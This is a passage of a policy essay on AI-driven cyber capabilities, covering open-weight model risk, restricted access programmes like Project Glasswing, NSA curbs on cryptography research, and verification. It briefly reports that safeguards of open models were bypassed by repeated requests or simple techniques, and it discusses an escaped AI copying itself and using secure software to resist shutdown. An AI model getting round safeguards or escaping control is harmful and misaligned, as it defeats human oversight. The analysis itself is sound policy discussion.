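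Often an attacker doesn't need to retrain the model. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, occasionally refused hacking tasks but complied after the request was repeated a few times. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past the safeguards of a model from the Chinese company Z.ai between 64 and 100 per cent of the time. These researchers work for Anthropic, a competitor that keeps its models closed, but the results from AISI, a government institute, are consistent with theirs.

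#### Marginal risk

That people can misuse a model doesn't show that releasing it makes the world more dangerous, because they might do the same harm without it. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues made this the basis of a framework in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). They define marginal risk as the risk that an open model adds to what closed models and existing technology, such as search engines, already make possible. Anyone who claims that a release is dangerous should:

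1. Name the threat, including who would carry it out and how.
2. Estimate how much of that harm already happens without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences.
4. Give evidence of how much harm open models add.
5. Ask how easily defenders could adapt.
6. State the assumptions and the uncertainty.

Kapoor and colleagues found that most earlier studies of misuse skipped some of these steps. For automated discovery of software flaws, they judged the marginal risk low, because attackers already had good tools and defenders could use the same models. That was reasonable given the models of early 2024, which could rarely find a serious flaw on their own. The framework is still useful, but the judgment that the risk is low needs updating.

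#### How far behind are open models?

The lag between open and closed models matters because it gives defenders time to prepare. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures it as the number of days since a publicly available closed model first matched the open model's score on a general index of ability. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind, up from 64 when its weights were released a month earlier. Epoch AI, a research group, puts the average lag in general ability since January at four months.

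The lag in hacking seems to be longer. AISI found that the leading open models of mid-2026 matched closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 is six to seven months behind on Epoch AI's separate index of hacking ability.

These periods are short for an organisation that takes a year to install a patch, and the models at the end of them are capable. In July 2026 British and American government testers gave Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine. K3 never used one to take full control of the target, whereas the best closed models did so for 20 of the 41 on average. But the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 completed AISI's simulated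 attack on a small company network in one attempt out of ten. Only a few closed models had completed it before.

GLM-5.3, which Z.ai had trained specifically to find vulnerabilities, followed in August. It scored 84.5 per cent on a test of finding known flaws, ahead of leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). That score probably overstates its ability, since Barry's broader index still puts it at least six months behind. Even so, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) found in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* that, with $1,000 of computing, the model could work out an attack on Firefox from fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users.

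#### What Moonshot removed

Moonshot tried to make Kimi K3.1 Pro less useful to attackers before releasing it, by removing material related to cyberattacks from its training. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results of Moonshot's in-house test, in which models try to exploit real software flaws:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
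| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the cuts (unreleased) | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 per cent. But without them the model would have improved on K3 by 57 percentage points, and they removed only about a sixth of that gain. This is probably because exploiting software depends mostly on understanding code, which Moonshot was trying to improve. Even if a developer leaves out training on breaking into computers, a model that is very good at programming will be able to do much of it anyway.

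Nobody outside Moonshot can fully check the comparison, because only the released version is public. It is also unclear how long the cuts will last, since someone with the weights and enough computing power could train the model on the missing material, much of which is on the internet.

The figures also show a weakness in the idea of marginal risk. Because DeepSeek's model was already available, even the uncut K3.1 Pro would have added less than five points to what anyone could download. Compared with K3, released three months earlier, it would have added 57. Every developer can truthfully say that its release adds little to what others have published, even while the hacking ability available to everyone rises steeply. A fair assessment should therefore also compare each model with what was available at a fixed earlier date.

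#### Has the harm appeared?

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes in favour of open models, argued in autumn 2026 that fears about them were exaggerated. He thought the world would have been more or less fine if Claude Mythos, the Anthropic model that first caused alarm, had become open-weight in April. He expected that attacks would have increased, but through existing trends speeding up rather than a sudden change. His evidence was that GLM-5.3 had similar abilities, and little seemed to have happened more than a month after its release.

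By 30 October, after weeks of critical flaws in widely used software, Lambert largely stood by this view but admitted he was nervous (*Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, 2026). He pointed out that an exploit is only one step in an attack. A criminal with a Firefox exploit still has to get people to visit a malicious website.

The rise in AI-assisted attacks that the NCSC reported began in September, soon after GLM-5.3 came out. This timing counts a little against Lambert, but the attackers Martin describes used open models as well as resold access to closed ones. Nobody has published how many used each, so the share that depended on open release is unknown. The dispute would be much easier to settle if investigators routinely recorded which model an attacker had used. For now, the evidence fits Lambert's description of an acceleration, but it covers only a few months and the models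 are improving quickly.

National restrictions on open release would probably achieve little. In December, the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about three months behind Kimi K3.1 Pro by Raschka's measure, so an American ban would have left the strongest downloadable model available. The US government debated a ban in the summer and decided against it, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, reads a joint June warning from the US, British, Canadian, Australian and New Zealand cybersecurity agencies as an admission that nobody can now keep these skills from malicious users.

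#### What defenders get from open models

A security team may not be allowed to send its source code, logs and vulnerability reports to an outside company. It can run an open-weight model on its own machines, as eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* points out, though it then has to handle access and monitoring itself. The supplier also cannot alter or withdraw a copy the team has built its defences around. Having its own copy matters most in an emergency, when a hospital under attack might find that an outside AI service is down or refuses to analyse the malware because the request looks like hacking.

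Open weights are useful to researchers too. AISI relies on them for some of its safety research, and Ament and colleagues could test GLM-5.3 on Firefox without any supplier's permission. Their findings showed browser makers a weakness in how they release fixes. Mozilla gives examples unrelated to security, such as a New Zealand broadcaster building speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market.

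Low prices help both defenders and attackers. A full run on AISI's simulated company network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which didn't get as far. If scanning a library costs a dollar, a maintainer with no budget can afford to do it, but criminals can also afford to scan thousands of targets.

### Secure systems for criminals

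If engineers make computers very hard to break into, the police will also struggle to get into some of them. Governments have fought over a version of this problem since the 1990s. End-to-end encryption lets only the people in a conversation read it, so the company that carries the messages cannot hand over readable copies when a judge orders it to.

Some governments want companies to build in a way for investigators to read messages, often called exceptional access. Harold Abelson and 14 other security specialists argued against this in *Keys Under Doormats* (2015), because it makes a system more complicated and therefore more likely to contain mistakes. They also argued that it creates a key, or a group of people with access, that spies and criminals will target. In 2024 American officials disclosed that Chinese state hackers had broken into US telephone companies and reached systems used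 for court-ordered wiretaps. Officials then advised people at risk to use end-to-end encryption.

Exceptional access would also conflict with open, verified software. The specification "only the sender and recipient can read this message" would have to become "only the sender, the recipient and whoever holds the government's key can read this message". Engineers could prove that a program meets the second specification, but that proof would not establish who holds the key.

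#### Lawful hacking

*Lawful Hacking* (2014), by Steven Bellovin, Matt Blaze, Sandy Clark and Susan Landau, proposed that the police, with a court's permission, use flaws that already exist in a suspect's device instead of having everyone's devices weakened. In 2016 an outside company sold the FBI a way into a dead terrorist's iPhone, and the FBI dropped its attempt to make Apple write software to unlock it. French and Dutch police later hacked EncroChat, an encrypted phone network popular with organised crime, which led to more than 6,500 arrests by 2023.

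This compromise depends on software continuing to have flaws. If Buterin's secure core worked as intended and criminals' phones were built on it, the police would lose one of their most effective methods. That is a real drawback, and in some cases, such as when people exchange child abuse images in private groups, the messages may be almost the only evidence.

Still, investigators would have other sources of evidence that do not depend on a flaw in the software. They can obtain location and payment records, seize a phone while it is unlocked, recruit informers or persuade one participant in a conversation to hand over the messages.

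Leaving flaws unfixed also harms people. The US National Security Agency (NSA) kept a Windows vulnerability secret for years and used it to gather intelligence. The exploit leaked in 2017, and within weeks the WannaCry malware had used it to disrupt at least 80 NHS trusts in England, forcing hospitals to cancel thousands of appointments. Microsoft had issued a patch two months before the attack, so slow installation was partly to blame. But everyone would have had more time to install the patch if the NSA had reported the flaw when it found it.

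Lawful hacking also works only while the police are better at finding flaws than criminals are. Now that anyone can download a model that finds flaws, criminals are more likely to already know about a flaw that the police keep for their own use, which strengthens the case for repairing it.

#### Criminal servers and uncontrolled AI

Criminals could use verified software to secure their servers and phones. In February 2024 an international police operation took over the servers of LockBit, a gang that encrypted victims' files and demanded payment. The gang's administrator blamed an unpatched flaw in PHP. Verified software might have made LockBit harder to shut down.

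Verifiable security could also protect an AI system that escaped its developers' control and copied itself to computers around the world. People trying to stop it might want to hack those computers, but if the AI could write its own security proofs, it might leave them no way in.

A machine running formally verified software can still lose its electricity or network connection, or be seized by police. An escaped AI also needs computers to run on, and it would find fewer of them if everyone else's software were secure. Withholding designs would barely slow an AI capable of outwitting a national cyber agency, since AI already writes millions of lines of proof for human engineers. Publishing them therefore adds little risk, even in the case that sounds most alarming.

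These replies assume that somebody with authority over the building wants the machine switched off. They are much weaker if the computers belong to a government or company that is on the AI's side or has been fooled by it. Then secure software would protect the wrong party, and outsiders would have to rely on diplomacy, sanctions or force.

### Why biology is different

Some lessons of software carry over to biology, though advocates of openness sometimes write as if they all did. In *The importance of full-stack openness and verifiability*, Buterin complains that the Covid vaccines depended on expensive proprietary processes that only a few factories could carry out, so poorer countries waited longer and often got worse vaccines. He also thinks that officials fed public mistrust by playing down the vaccines' risks. His preferred model is PopVax, an Indian company with funding from Balvi,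 a fund he set up. PopVax aims to develop vaccines more cheaply and openly, so that more countries can make them and outside scientists can check the evidence.

Publishing how to make a vaccine mainly helps people who want to prevent disease. Some laboratory skills are useful both for making vaccines and for causing harm, but a vaccine recipe doesn't include instructions for making a pathogen spread more easily. An open recipe doesn't guarantee speed, because countries still need factories, trained staff and clinical trials. Corbevax, a Covid vaccine that researchers in Texas developed without patenting it, received authorisation in India in December 2021, a year after the first ones were authorised elsewhere.

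Sensor designs are similarly safe to publish. Buterin wants cheap devices that monitor the air for pollution and pathogens, and people are more likely to accept one in a school or office if they can check that it isn't recording their conversations. Somebody planning a biological attack could study the design to learn what the sensor misses. But Kerckhoffs's advice applies here, because a monitoring network that relies on a secret design will fail once an attacker gets hold of a single device. Sensors that look for many kinds of genetic material at once are better, because they are difficult to evade even for someone who knows how they work.

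Publishing a way to make a pathogen more dangerous does not lead to a quick repair, as publishing a software flaw often does. By 2011 two research teams had made H5N1 bird flu spread between ferrets, which catch flu much as humans do. The American government's biosecurity advisers asked the journals to leave out the methods. Supporters of publication argued that health agencies needed the details to recognise dangerous mutations in the wild. The disagreement was about how much the details would help those agencies and how much they would help people who wanted to do harm. The advisers reversed their decision in March 2012 after seeing revised papers, and both papers appeared in full.

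Weaknesses in human immunity are much harder to fix than weaknesses in software. A software company can write a patch in a day, test it on copies of the program and send it to millions of machines overnight. In January 2020 scientists designed a Covid vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence, but testing took until December, and production and delivery took much longer. Each person then had to agree to an injection, protection faded and the virus changed. If somebody published a new weakness in human immunity, attackers could use it at once, while defenders might need years to fix it. There may also be no equivalent of formal verification, because no one has a complete specification of the human body.

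The difference affects AI models too. Moonshot's cuts had a limited effect because programming and hacking draw on the same knowledge, and the cuts that did work would also have weakened the model for defenders. Most biologists never need to know how to make a pathogen more dangerous, so a developer can leave that knowledge out of a model with little loss to legitimate users. Kyle O'Brien and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by filtering such material out of the training data of small language models. The models still answered questions on the subject poorly after further training on 300 million tokens (fragments of words) of relevant text, and their other abilities did not suffer. They could still use dangerous information that somebody gave them, so the method works best if the information isn't easy to find elsewhere.

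### Which releases are safe?

These cases suggest three tests for a release: who benefits first, whether people can repair the harm, and whether the developer can undo it.

The question of who benefits first is partly one of timing. Suppose defenders take *D* months to protect themselves after learning of a danger, attackers take *A* months to make use of the release, and defenders have a head start of *H* months. The period of exposure is then:

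exposure = D − A − H

A negative result means that defenders are ready in time. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai gave vetted security partners two weeks with GLM-5.3 before publishing the weights. If attackers could use the model immediately, a software project that needed one month to find and fix its flaws would have been exposed for two weeks, even if it had been a partner. A water company that needed a year would have been exposed for eleven and a half months. Anthropic released Mythos only to selected defenders, who had roughly five months before a comparable open model arrived. With that head start, the software project would have been safe, but the water company would still have been exposed for seven months.

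The formula also shows why a head start has to go to people who can use it. Fasano and colleagues report that Anthropic's partners found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, but attackers can still exploit any that remain unfixed when the open model appears.

A company can usually fix a flaw in its software, but it cannot always repair the resulting damage. A bank can refund stolen money, but nobody can make leaked medical records private again or bring back a patient who died while a hospital's computers were down. Harm from software flaws is therefore harder to repair than the contrast with biology implies, especially where the software controls physical equipment.

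Developers can almost never withdraw what they have published. This does no harm for a process for making a vaccine, because there is no reason to withdraw it. For an open-weight model or a method of altering pathogens, developers have to do all the testing before they publish.

| Release | Who benefits first? | Can people repair the harm? |
|---|---|---|
| Tools that find and patch flaws | Maintainers, if they have time to use them | Usually |
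| Open-weight models with strong hacking skills | Well-staffed defenders, but attackers where patching is slow | The flaws, yes; some of the damage, no |
| Verified software | Everyone who installs it, including some criminals | Police can often find other evidence |
| Vaccine processes and sensor designs | Defenders | There is little to repair |
| Methods of making pathogens more dangerous | Attackers | No |

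By these tests, developers should publish defensive tools, verified software, vaccine processes and sensor designs, and scientists should withhold methods that make pathogens more dangerous unless there is an exceptional reason to share them. Open-weight models with strong hacking skills are harder to judge. A developer that wants to release one could reasonably give the maintainers of the most important software access first, and base the delay before public release on how long their repairs take. Two weeks is long enough to measure how well a model can hack, but too short for most organisations to fix the vulnerabilities it finds.

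## Who would control the defensive capability?

A developer that gives defenders early access to a powerful model has to decide who counts as a defender. As long as only a few companies or governments have the best tools for finding flaws and writing proofs, they decide whose software gets repaired first. They can also use these tools offensively, since anyone who finds a flaw can report it, sell it or keep it for an attack. This concentration of capability is especially awkward for d/acc, because Buterin wants a defence that does not depend on a powerful protector.

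The objection applies even to a company with good intentions. Such a company learns about each flaw before the software's owner does, chooses which programs to search first and can stop whenever it likes. The safeguards on its public models do not restrain its own staff. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* explains that the restricted model of that name and the public Claude Fable 5.2 are the same underlying model and differ only in their safeguards.

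### Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026 to give defenders a "head start" with Claude Mythos Preview. Its eleven named partners were mostly large technology and security companies, such as Microsoft, Google, Apple and CrowdStrike, but also included the bank JPMorganChase and the non-profit Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company promised up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. Maintainers therefore got far more help as free use of Anthropic's own product than as money they could spend on staff.

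In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Choosing partners by how many people an attack could affect is a sensible way to limit total harm, but it excludes a town's water company by design. The same announcement predicts that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will need the most advanced tools, and Anthropic had reached at most one in a thousand of them with its roughly 200 partners.

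The US government then showed that Anthropic did not fully control access either. On 9 June the company released Fable 5 to the public and offered Glasswing partners an upgrade to Mythos 5. Three days later, an export-control order barred all foreign nationals from using either model, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company could comply only by switching both models off for everyone. The order gave no details, but Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way round Fable's safeguards. It replied that the demonstration of this method had found only a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could also find.

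Anthropic later restored Mythos 5 for some American organisations, with the government's approval. Mythos Preview had stayed available throughout, so no partner lost all access. But a European power company that had started to rely on Mythos 5 would have lost it overnight because of a dispute about a different product, and would have waited longer than its American counterparts to get it back.

In October Anthropic replaced its list of partners with three levels of access, for which any security team can apply. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out the rules:

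| Level | Who can apply | Main uses | Most users per organisation | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Organisations and individuals | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming flaws | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team | Organisations | Authorised attacks, writing exploits | 75 | Two weeks, but currently longer |
| Specialized | Organisations | Authorised attacks on critical infrastructure | 25 | None |

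Glasswing's members moved to the Specialized level, where Anthropic and the US government jointly review every application. The new rules are much more open than the April list, and the price has also fallen. Mythos Preview cost $125 per million output tokens once the free credits ran out, while the more capable Mythos 5.2 costs $40.

### OpenAI's trusted access

OpenAI started from a different principle, writing in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) that it did not think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". Its Trusted Access for Cyber programme, which began in February 2026, relies on identity checks and published criteria that software can increasingly apply without human judgment. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reported that in April OpenAI was expanding the programme to thousands of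 individuals and hundreds of teams, while Mythos Preview was available to about 40 organisations.

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates the levels of access with two requests. The first is for a working exploit for a published flaw, which GPT-5.5 refuses by default but provides to verified defenders. The second is to run the exploit against a live website. GPT-5.5 refuses this even for verified defenders, and only GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI offers to a smaller group, does it. The Cyber version mainly refuses less, and OpenAI did not expect it to be much better at hacking than GPT-5.5.

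OpenAI's criteria make its decisions more predictable, but OpenAI writes the criteria. Its most permissive model went first to selected vendors, organisations and researchers. By October the two companies' programmes had become quite similar. Both give many people moderate access after an identity check and reserve the most dangerous uses for a few organisations.

### The case for a head start

Shaun Ee and colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, had set out the reasoning a year earlier in *Asymmetry by Design* (2025). They proposed a strategy called differential access, in which developers shape who gets AI hacking skills so that defenders benefit more than attackers. They argued that developers should promote access to the safest tools, manage access to riskier ones and deny access to the most dangerous by default. Even for the most dangerous tools,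 they wanted defenders to have priority among the few who get access.

Glasswing's early results support this reasoning. Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and another in the video software FFmpeg, in a line that automated tests had run five million times. The maintainers patched both before Anthropic described them. If Anthropic had released the model to everyone at once, attackers could have found these flaws just as easily.

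The advantage is temporary, since Anthropic expected many other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months. The head start therefore helps only to the extent that defenders fix flaws in that time, and judging by Anthropic's ledger, they fix far fewer than they need to. In June the company said it would shift its support from finding flaws towards fixing them. It also sells Claude Security, a scanner that at first used one of its public models. CyberScoop reported that customers had used it to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks, so defenders without access to Mythos could still fix flaws.

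### Defenders without access

Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. Lobbying favours organisations with contacts and spare staff, and many important programs are maintained by people who have neither.

Daniel Stenberg leads the development of curl, a data transfer tool that runs on billions of devices. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026), he describes accepting an offer of access to the AI model Mythos and then waiting for weeks. In the end, somebody who already had access scanned the code for him. The report listed five confirmed vulnerabilities, but curl's security team accepted only one, of low severity. Stenberg concluded that much of the excitement about the model was marketing. However, other AI tools had already been used to check curl's code, so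 this was a hard test and gives little evidence of what Mythos would find in neglected software.

Maintainers can now apply for themselves, but individuals qualify only for the Defense level, which covers confirming flaws but not developing exploits. That limit could matter for flaws like PHP's memory fault, which went unrepaired for two years partly because nobody could show that it was exploitable. Small firms that test other companies' security can apply for the Red Team level without the usual accreditation if they have a business registration at least a year old, two certified testers and evidence of recent work. These requirements are reasonable precautions against criminals posing as security firms, but they also exclude real firms that are less than a year old.

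Security companies face a more serious difficulty because approval covers only an organisation's own systems by default. A firm that wants to use the models to protect its customers has to submit each service to Anthropic, and products that let customers instruct the model directly are not yet eligible. Anthropic has good reason to worry about resale, since some of the autumn's attackers used resold access. But it also sells Claude Security, which now runs on Mythos 5.2, so it is judging its competitors' products. An outside body could make these decisions without that conflict of interest. Anthropic suggested in April that an independent organisation might eventually be the best home for such work.

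Governments also had to wait for access to Mythos Preview. Britain's AISI was testing it in April. ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, and NATO had reportedly received access by June (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations*, 2026). A government that depends on a foreign company for the best way to find weaknesses in its own systems has reason to want an alternative, even if the company treats it well.

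### Can cheaper models find the same flaws?

If a cheap open-weight model could find the vulnerabilities that Mythos finds, nobody would need Anthropic's permission to look for them, and restricting Mythos would achieve very little. The case for restricted access and the objection to it therefore both depend on how far the restricted models are ahead of open-weight ones.

Stanislav Fort of AISLE, a company that sells its own AI system for finding vulnerabilities, tested this soon after Glasswing began. For *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* (2026), he isolated the code relevant to flaws that Anthropic had publicised and showed it to small, inexpensive models. All eight models recognised a serious flaw in the FreeBSD operating system, including an open-weight model that uses only 3.6 billion parameters at a time. Another small open model worked out most of the 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw. However,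 a model that did well on one flaw could fail on another.

Critics objected that Fort had done the hardest part of the work by showing the models where to look. Fort replied that a well-designed system can split a whole program into pieces and give each one to a cheap model. Whether this works depends largely on how often the models raise false alarms, and several of them still reported a flaw when given the repaired FreeBSD code.

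Suppose a program has 10,000 functions, ten of which contain a serious flaw. A model that recognises all ten, but also raises an alarm on 20 per cent of the sound functions, produces 2,008 reports, of which about one in 200 is real. If the false-alarm rate were 1 per cent, there would be about 110 reports, one in 11 of them real, and a small team could check them. Fort's test shows that small models can recognise some important flaws, but not that they can find them without raising more false alarms than maintainers can check. A better test would give each system the whole program, without hints, and count the hours people spend checking its reports.

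Anthropic's claim that other models could find the flaws in the government's demonstration is weaker evidence than it looks. The company made the claim in its statement about the June order, when it was trying to get its product back on sale, and it described the flaws as simple. The lag of several months between open and closed models is a better guide for difficult flaws. It suggests that defenders who cannot get restricted access will usually get a comparable model later, at about the same time as attackers.

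### Weaknesses in cryptography

In December 2026 the argument shifted from flaws in programs to flaws in the mathematics behind encryption. Much of the internet's encryption relies on problems that ordinary computers cannot solve in a reasonable time, such as factoring a very large number. A big enough quantum computer could solve some of them, so the US standards agency NIST has approved "post-quantum" replacements. Most of these rely on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions.

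Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced in a joint statement on 5 December that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in some cryptography in use today. They did not name the affected methods, but said that the weaknesses do not extend to NIST's post-quantum standards and pose no immediate threat to the public. Both had told the US government, restricted access to the findings and added safeguards so that their models would not help people develop such attacks. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the two companies, and to a lesser extent Google, had told officials they had not broken encryption but plausibly could with enough computing power.

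The statement followed a confusing week. On 30 November Anthropic published unrelated work on lattices, including a theoretical quantum attack. Two days later the NSA called for a faster move to post-quantum encryption, citing private disclosures from AI companies. The same day it joined other agencies in saying there was no "immediate and widespread threat", according to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026). Bitcoin lost more than 20 per cent of its value.

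#### The reported pause

The New York Times then reported an NSA request for OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on breaking encryption. Reuters' sources said that both companies and Google had done so, Anthropic as early as October. Constantin (2026), in *NSA AI cryptography curbs*, summarises three further measures that the agency was reportedly considering:

- Researchers at AI companies would need government security clearances for sensitive work on cryptography.
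- Commercial users of AI would face limits on searching cryptographic methods for flaws.
- The NSA would get a first look at any important discovery.

Reuters could not establish whether these would become formal rules or who would enforce them. The joint statement mentions no pause, and VandeHei found it unclear whether every company had agreed to one. On 8 December the NSA disputed the reports and said it was not slowing AI (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). The accounts may be compatible, because an agency can ask for a pause in one kind of research without trying to slow AI as a whole.

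There is a serious case for such a pause. Replacing a broken encryption method is slow, because every bank, phone and website that uses it has to switch to another. Even Anthropic and OpenAI, which had more warning than anyone, don't expect to finish switching until the first half of 2027. Spies can also record encrypted traffic now and read it once they have an attack, and later upgrades can't protect what was already recorded. VandeHei reports that intelligence officials feared China might steal the companies' work, and a pause would keep the companies from developing attacks that could be stolen.

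#### Goldwasser's reply

Shafi Goldwasser, who shared the 2012 Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, accepts part of this case. She supports careful disclosure and closer coordination between the companies, the security agencies and academic cryptographers, but objects to slowing the research itself (Goldwasser, 2026, *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*). People trust an encryption method because experts have tried for years to break it and failed, and researchers in other countries will keep trying whatever American companies do. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in the subject, but cryptographers held this view long before AI.

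Her argument is particularly strong for the post-quantum standards. If the internet is about to move to them in a hurry, this is an especially bad time to stop looking for their weaknesses. A pause that covered only attacks on the old methods would avoid this problem, but it is unclear from the reports whether the NSA made that distinction.

The security expert Christopher Soghoian put the practical objection more bluntly: "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." Wheatley (2026) adds in *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research* that clearance rules would probably shut out the companies' foreign researchers, some from work they had begun, while Chinese companies carried on.

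History is less clear than Soghoian's remark suggests. IBM's researchers knew about differential cryptanalysis, a powerful way of attacking ciphers, by 1974 and kept it secret after discussions with the NSA. Academics did not publish it until around 1990. But British intelligence had invented a form of public-key encryption by 1973, and academics reinvented it within four years. A monopoly lasts longest when few outsiders are working on the problem. Two companies have just found weaknesses independently, within months of each other, so a monopoly on this capability would probably be short. But both are American and have enormous computing power, so their success does not prove that anyone else is close.

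The first look is the most worrying of the three proposals, because the NSA both protects American communications and breaks into foreign ones. An agency that learns of a weakness first has to choose whether to get it fixed or exploit it, and outsiders cannot see how it chooses. *The New Crypto Wars* (Hinchcliffe, 2026) describes Dual_EC, a random-number generator that became a US standard in 2006 with the NSA's support. A year later, two researchers showed that whoever had chosen its constants might be able to predict its output. NIST dropped it in 2014, after leaked documents described NSA efforts to weaken commercial cryptography.

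Open research can also reduce suspicion of an agency. For years, people suspected that the NSA had chosen the unexplained constants in some widely used encryption standards because it knew of a weakness in them. Hinchcliffe reports that in October 2026 Anthropic showed that a conventional random-number generator, started from timestamps, could have produced the numbers behind those constants. This makes deliberate sabotage less plausible. If only the NSA had been allowed to do such research, few people would have believed the result.

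The agency's influence may already reach well beyond cryptography. VandeHei reports that it examines unreleased models more closely than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. He says this resembles "a secret regulatory regime", though he regards the cooperation as smart and proactive. The NSA has expertise no other federal agency can match, but companies and users cannot contest criteria they have never seen. After the June order, Anthropic said that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law.

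### Producers, users and copyleft

Buterin's essay on full-stack openness gives a more general reason to distrust access programmes. He argues that the civilisations that gained most from new technologies produced them rather than consumed them. Equal access to somebody else's closed service can provide only a small part of that gain, and it fails in circumstances the service's planners did not treat as normal. The June order, which cut off every customer within hours, supports the second claim.

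Buterin's preferred remedy for software is copyleft, a licence condition requiring anyone who distributes a modified version of a program to publish its source code on the same terms. A permissive licence lets a company build a closed product from open code. In *Why I used to prefer permissive licenses and now favor copyleft* (2025), he explains that he changed his mind partly because of economies of scale. If a company with twice the resources makes more than twice the progress, its lead keeps growing. Compulsory sharing lets the others catch up without requiring a government to decide who has become too powerful.

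Copyleft licensing works best when code is the scarce resource. seL4's kernel has a copyleft licence, so a carmaker that sells vehicles with an improved version must give its customers the source code, and its rivals can then benefit too. The improved version would need a new proof. A copyleft secure core could thus spread without any one supplier controlling it.

AI models depend much less on code. Ben Cottier and colleagues estimated in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (2024) that the cost of training the most expensive models had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016, and would pass a billion dollars by 2027. Most of that money goes on chips and staff, which a licence cannot require a company to share. Ordinary copyleft licences also require only those who distribute a program to share its source code, while Anthropic and OpenAI keep their models on servers and sell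 access to them. Some licences extend this duty to online services, but they don't bind a company that writes its own training code.

Copyleft therefore cannot make most countries or companies producers of frontier models, but they may not need to be. A team that writes and maintains a secure operating system is a producer in Buterin's sense even if it rents the AI that helps. This arrangement is safe as long as the team can switch suppliers. Open-weight models make switching possible, although the team then depends on a handful of mainly Chinese companies to keep publishing better ones.

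### Publishing the proofs but not the model

With formal verification, a company can compromise by keeping its model private and publishing the model's proofs, which outsiders can check without access to the model. Anthropic and Theorem have done this for some of the libraries they verified.

Proofs are also safer to publish than most results of security research, because they show which attacks will not work rather than where a flaw was, as a patch does. But if a company tries to verify hundreds of libraries and names the ones it could not, attackers could use that list to decide where to search. The company could avoid this by telling the maintainers first and publishing the failures after a fixed delay.

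In April, Anthropic published cryptographic hashes of its reports on flaws that nobody had repaired. A hash is a fingerprint of a file, like those people use to check downloads. It reveals nothing useful about the report, but once Anthropic publishes the report, anyone can confirm that it matches the hash. This makes it harder for a company to hide how long it has known about a flaw, provided it publishes a hash for everything it finds, but it doesn't protect anyone in the meantime.

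Cryptography is harder, because a full proof that an encryption method is weak usually shows how to attack it. Zero-knowledge proofs, which Goldwasser and two colleagues invented in the 1980s, offer a solution because they convince people that a statement is true without revealing why. Google's quantum researchers used one in March 2026 to show that they had found a more efficient quantum attack on a common type of encryption, without publishing the attack. Anthropic and OpenAI could do something similar, so that banks and foreign governments would not have to trust them or the NSA about how serious the weaknesses are.

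#### What outsiders would still depend on

Nobody can revoke a published proof, which is a great advantage over access to a model. The June order disabled Mythos 5 within hours, but no government can invalidate a correct proof. A library that has a proof today will still have it if Anthropic goes bankrupt or falls out with the library's maintainers.

The library will need new proofs as its code changes, though, and the company may lose interest in providing them. The company also chooses which programs to verify and, usually, which properties to prove. It might start with the libraries that its largest customers use, or prove that a program never crashes, even though the maintainers are more worried about leaked passwords. Since the model that writes the proofs also finds the flaws, the company keeps its advantage in attacking software it has not yet helped to secure.

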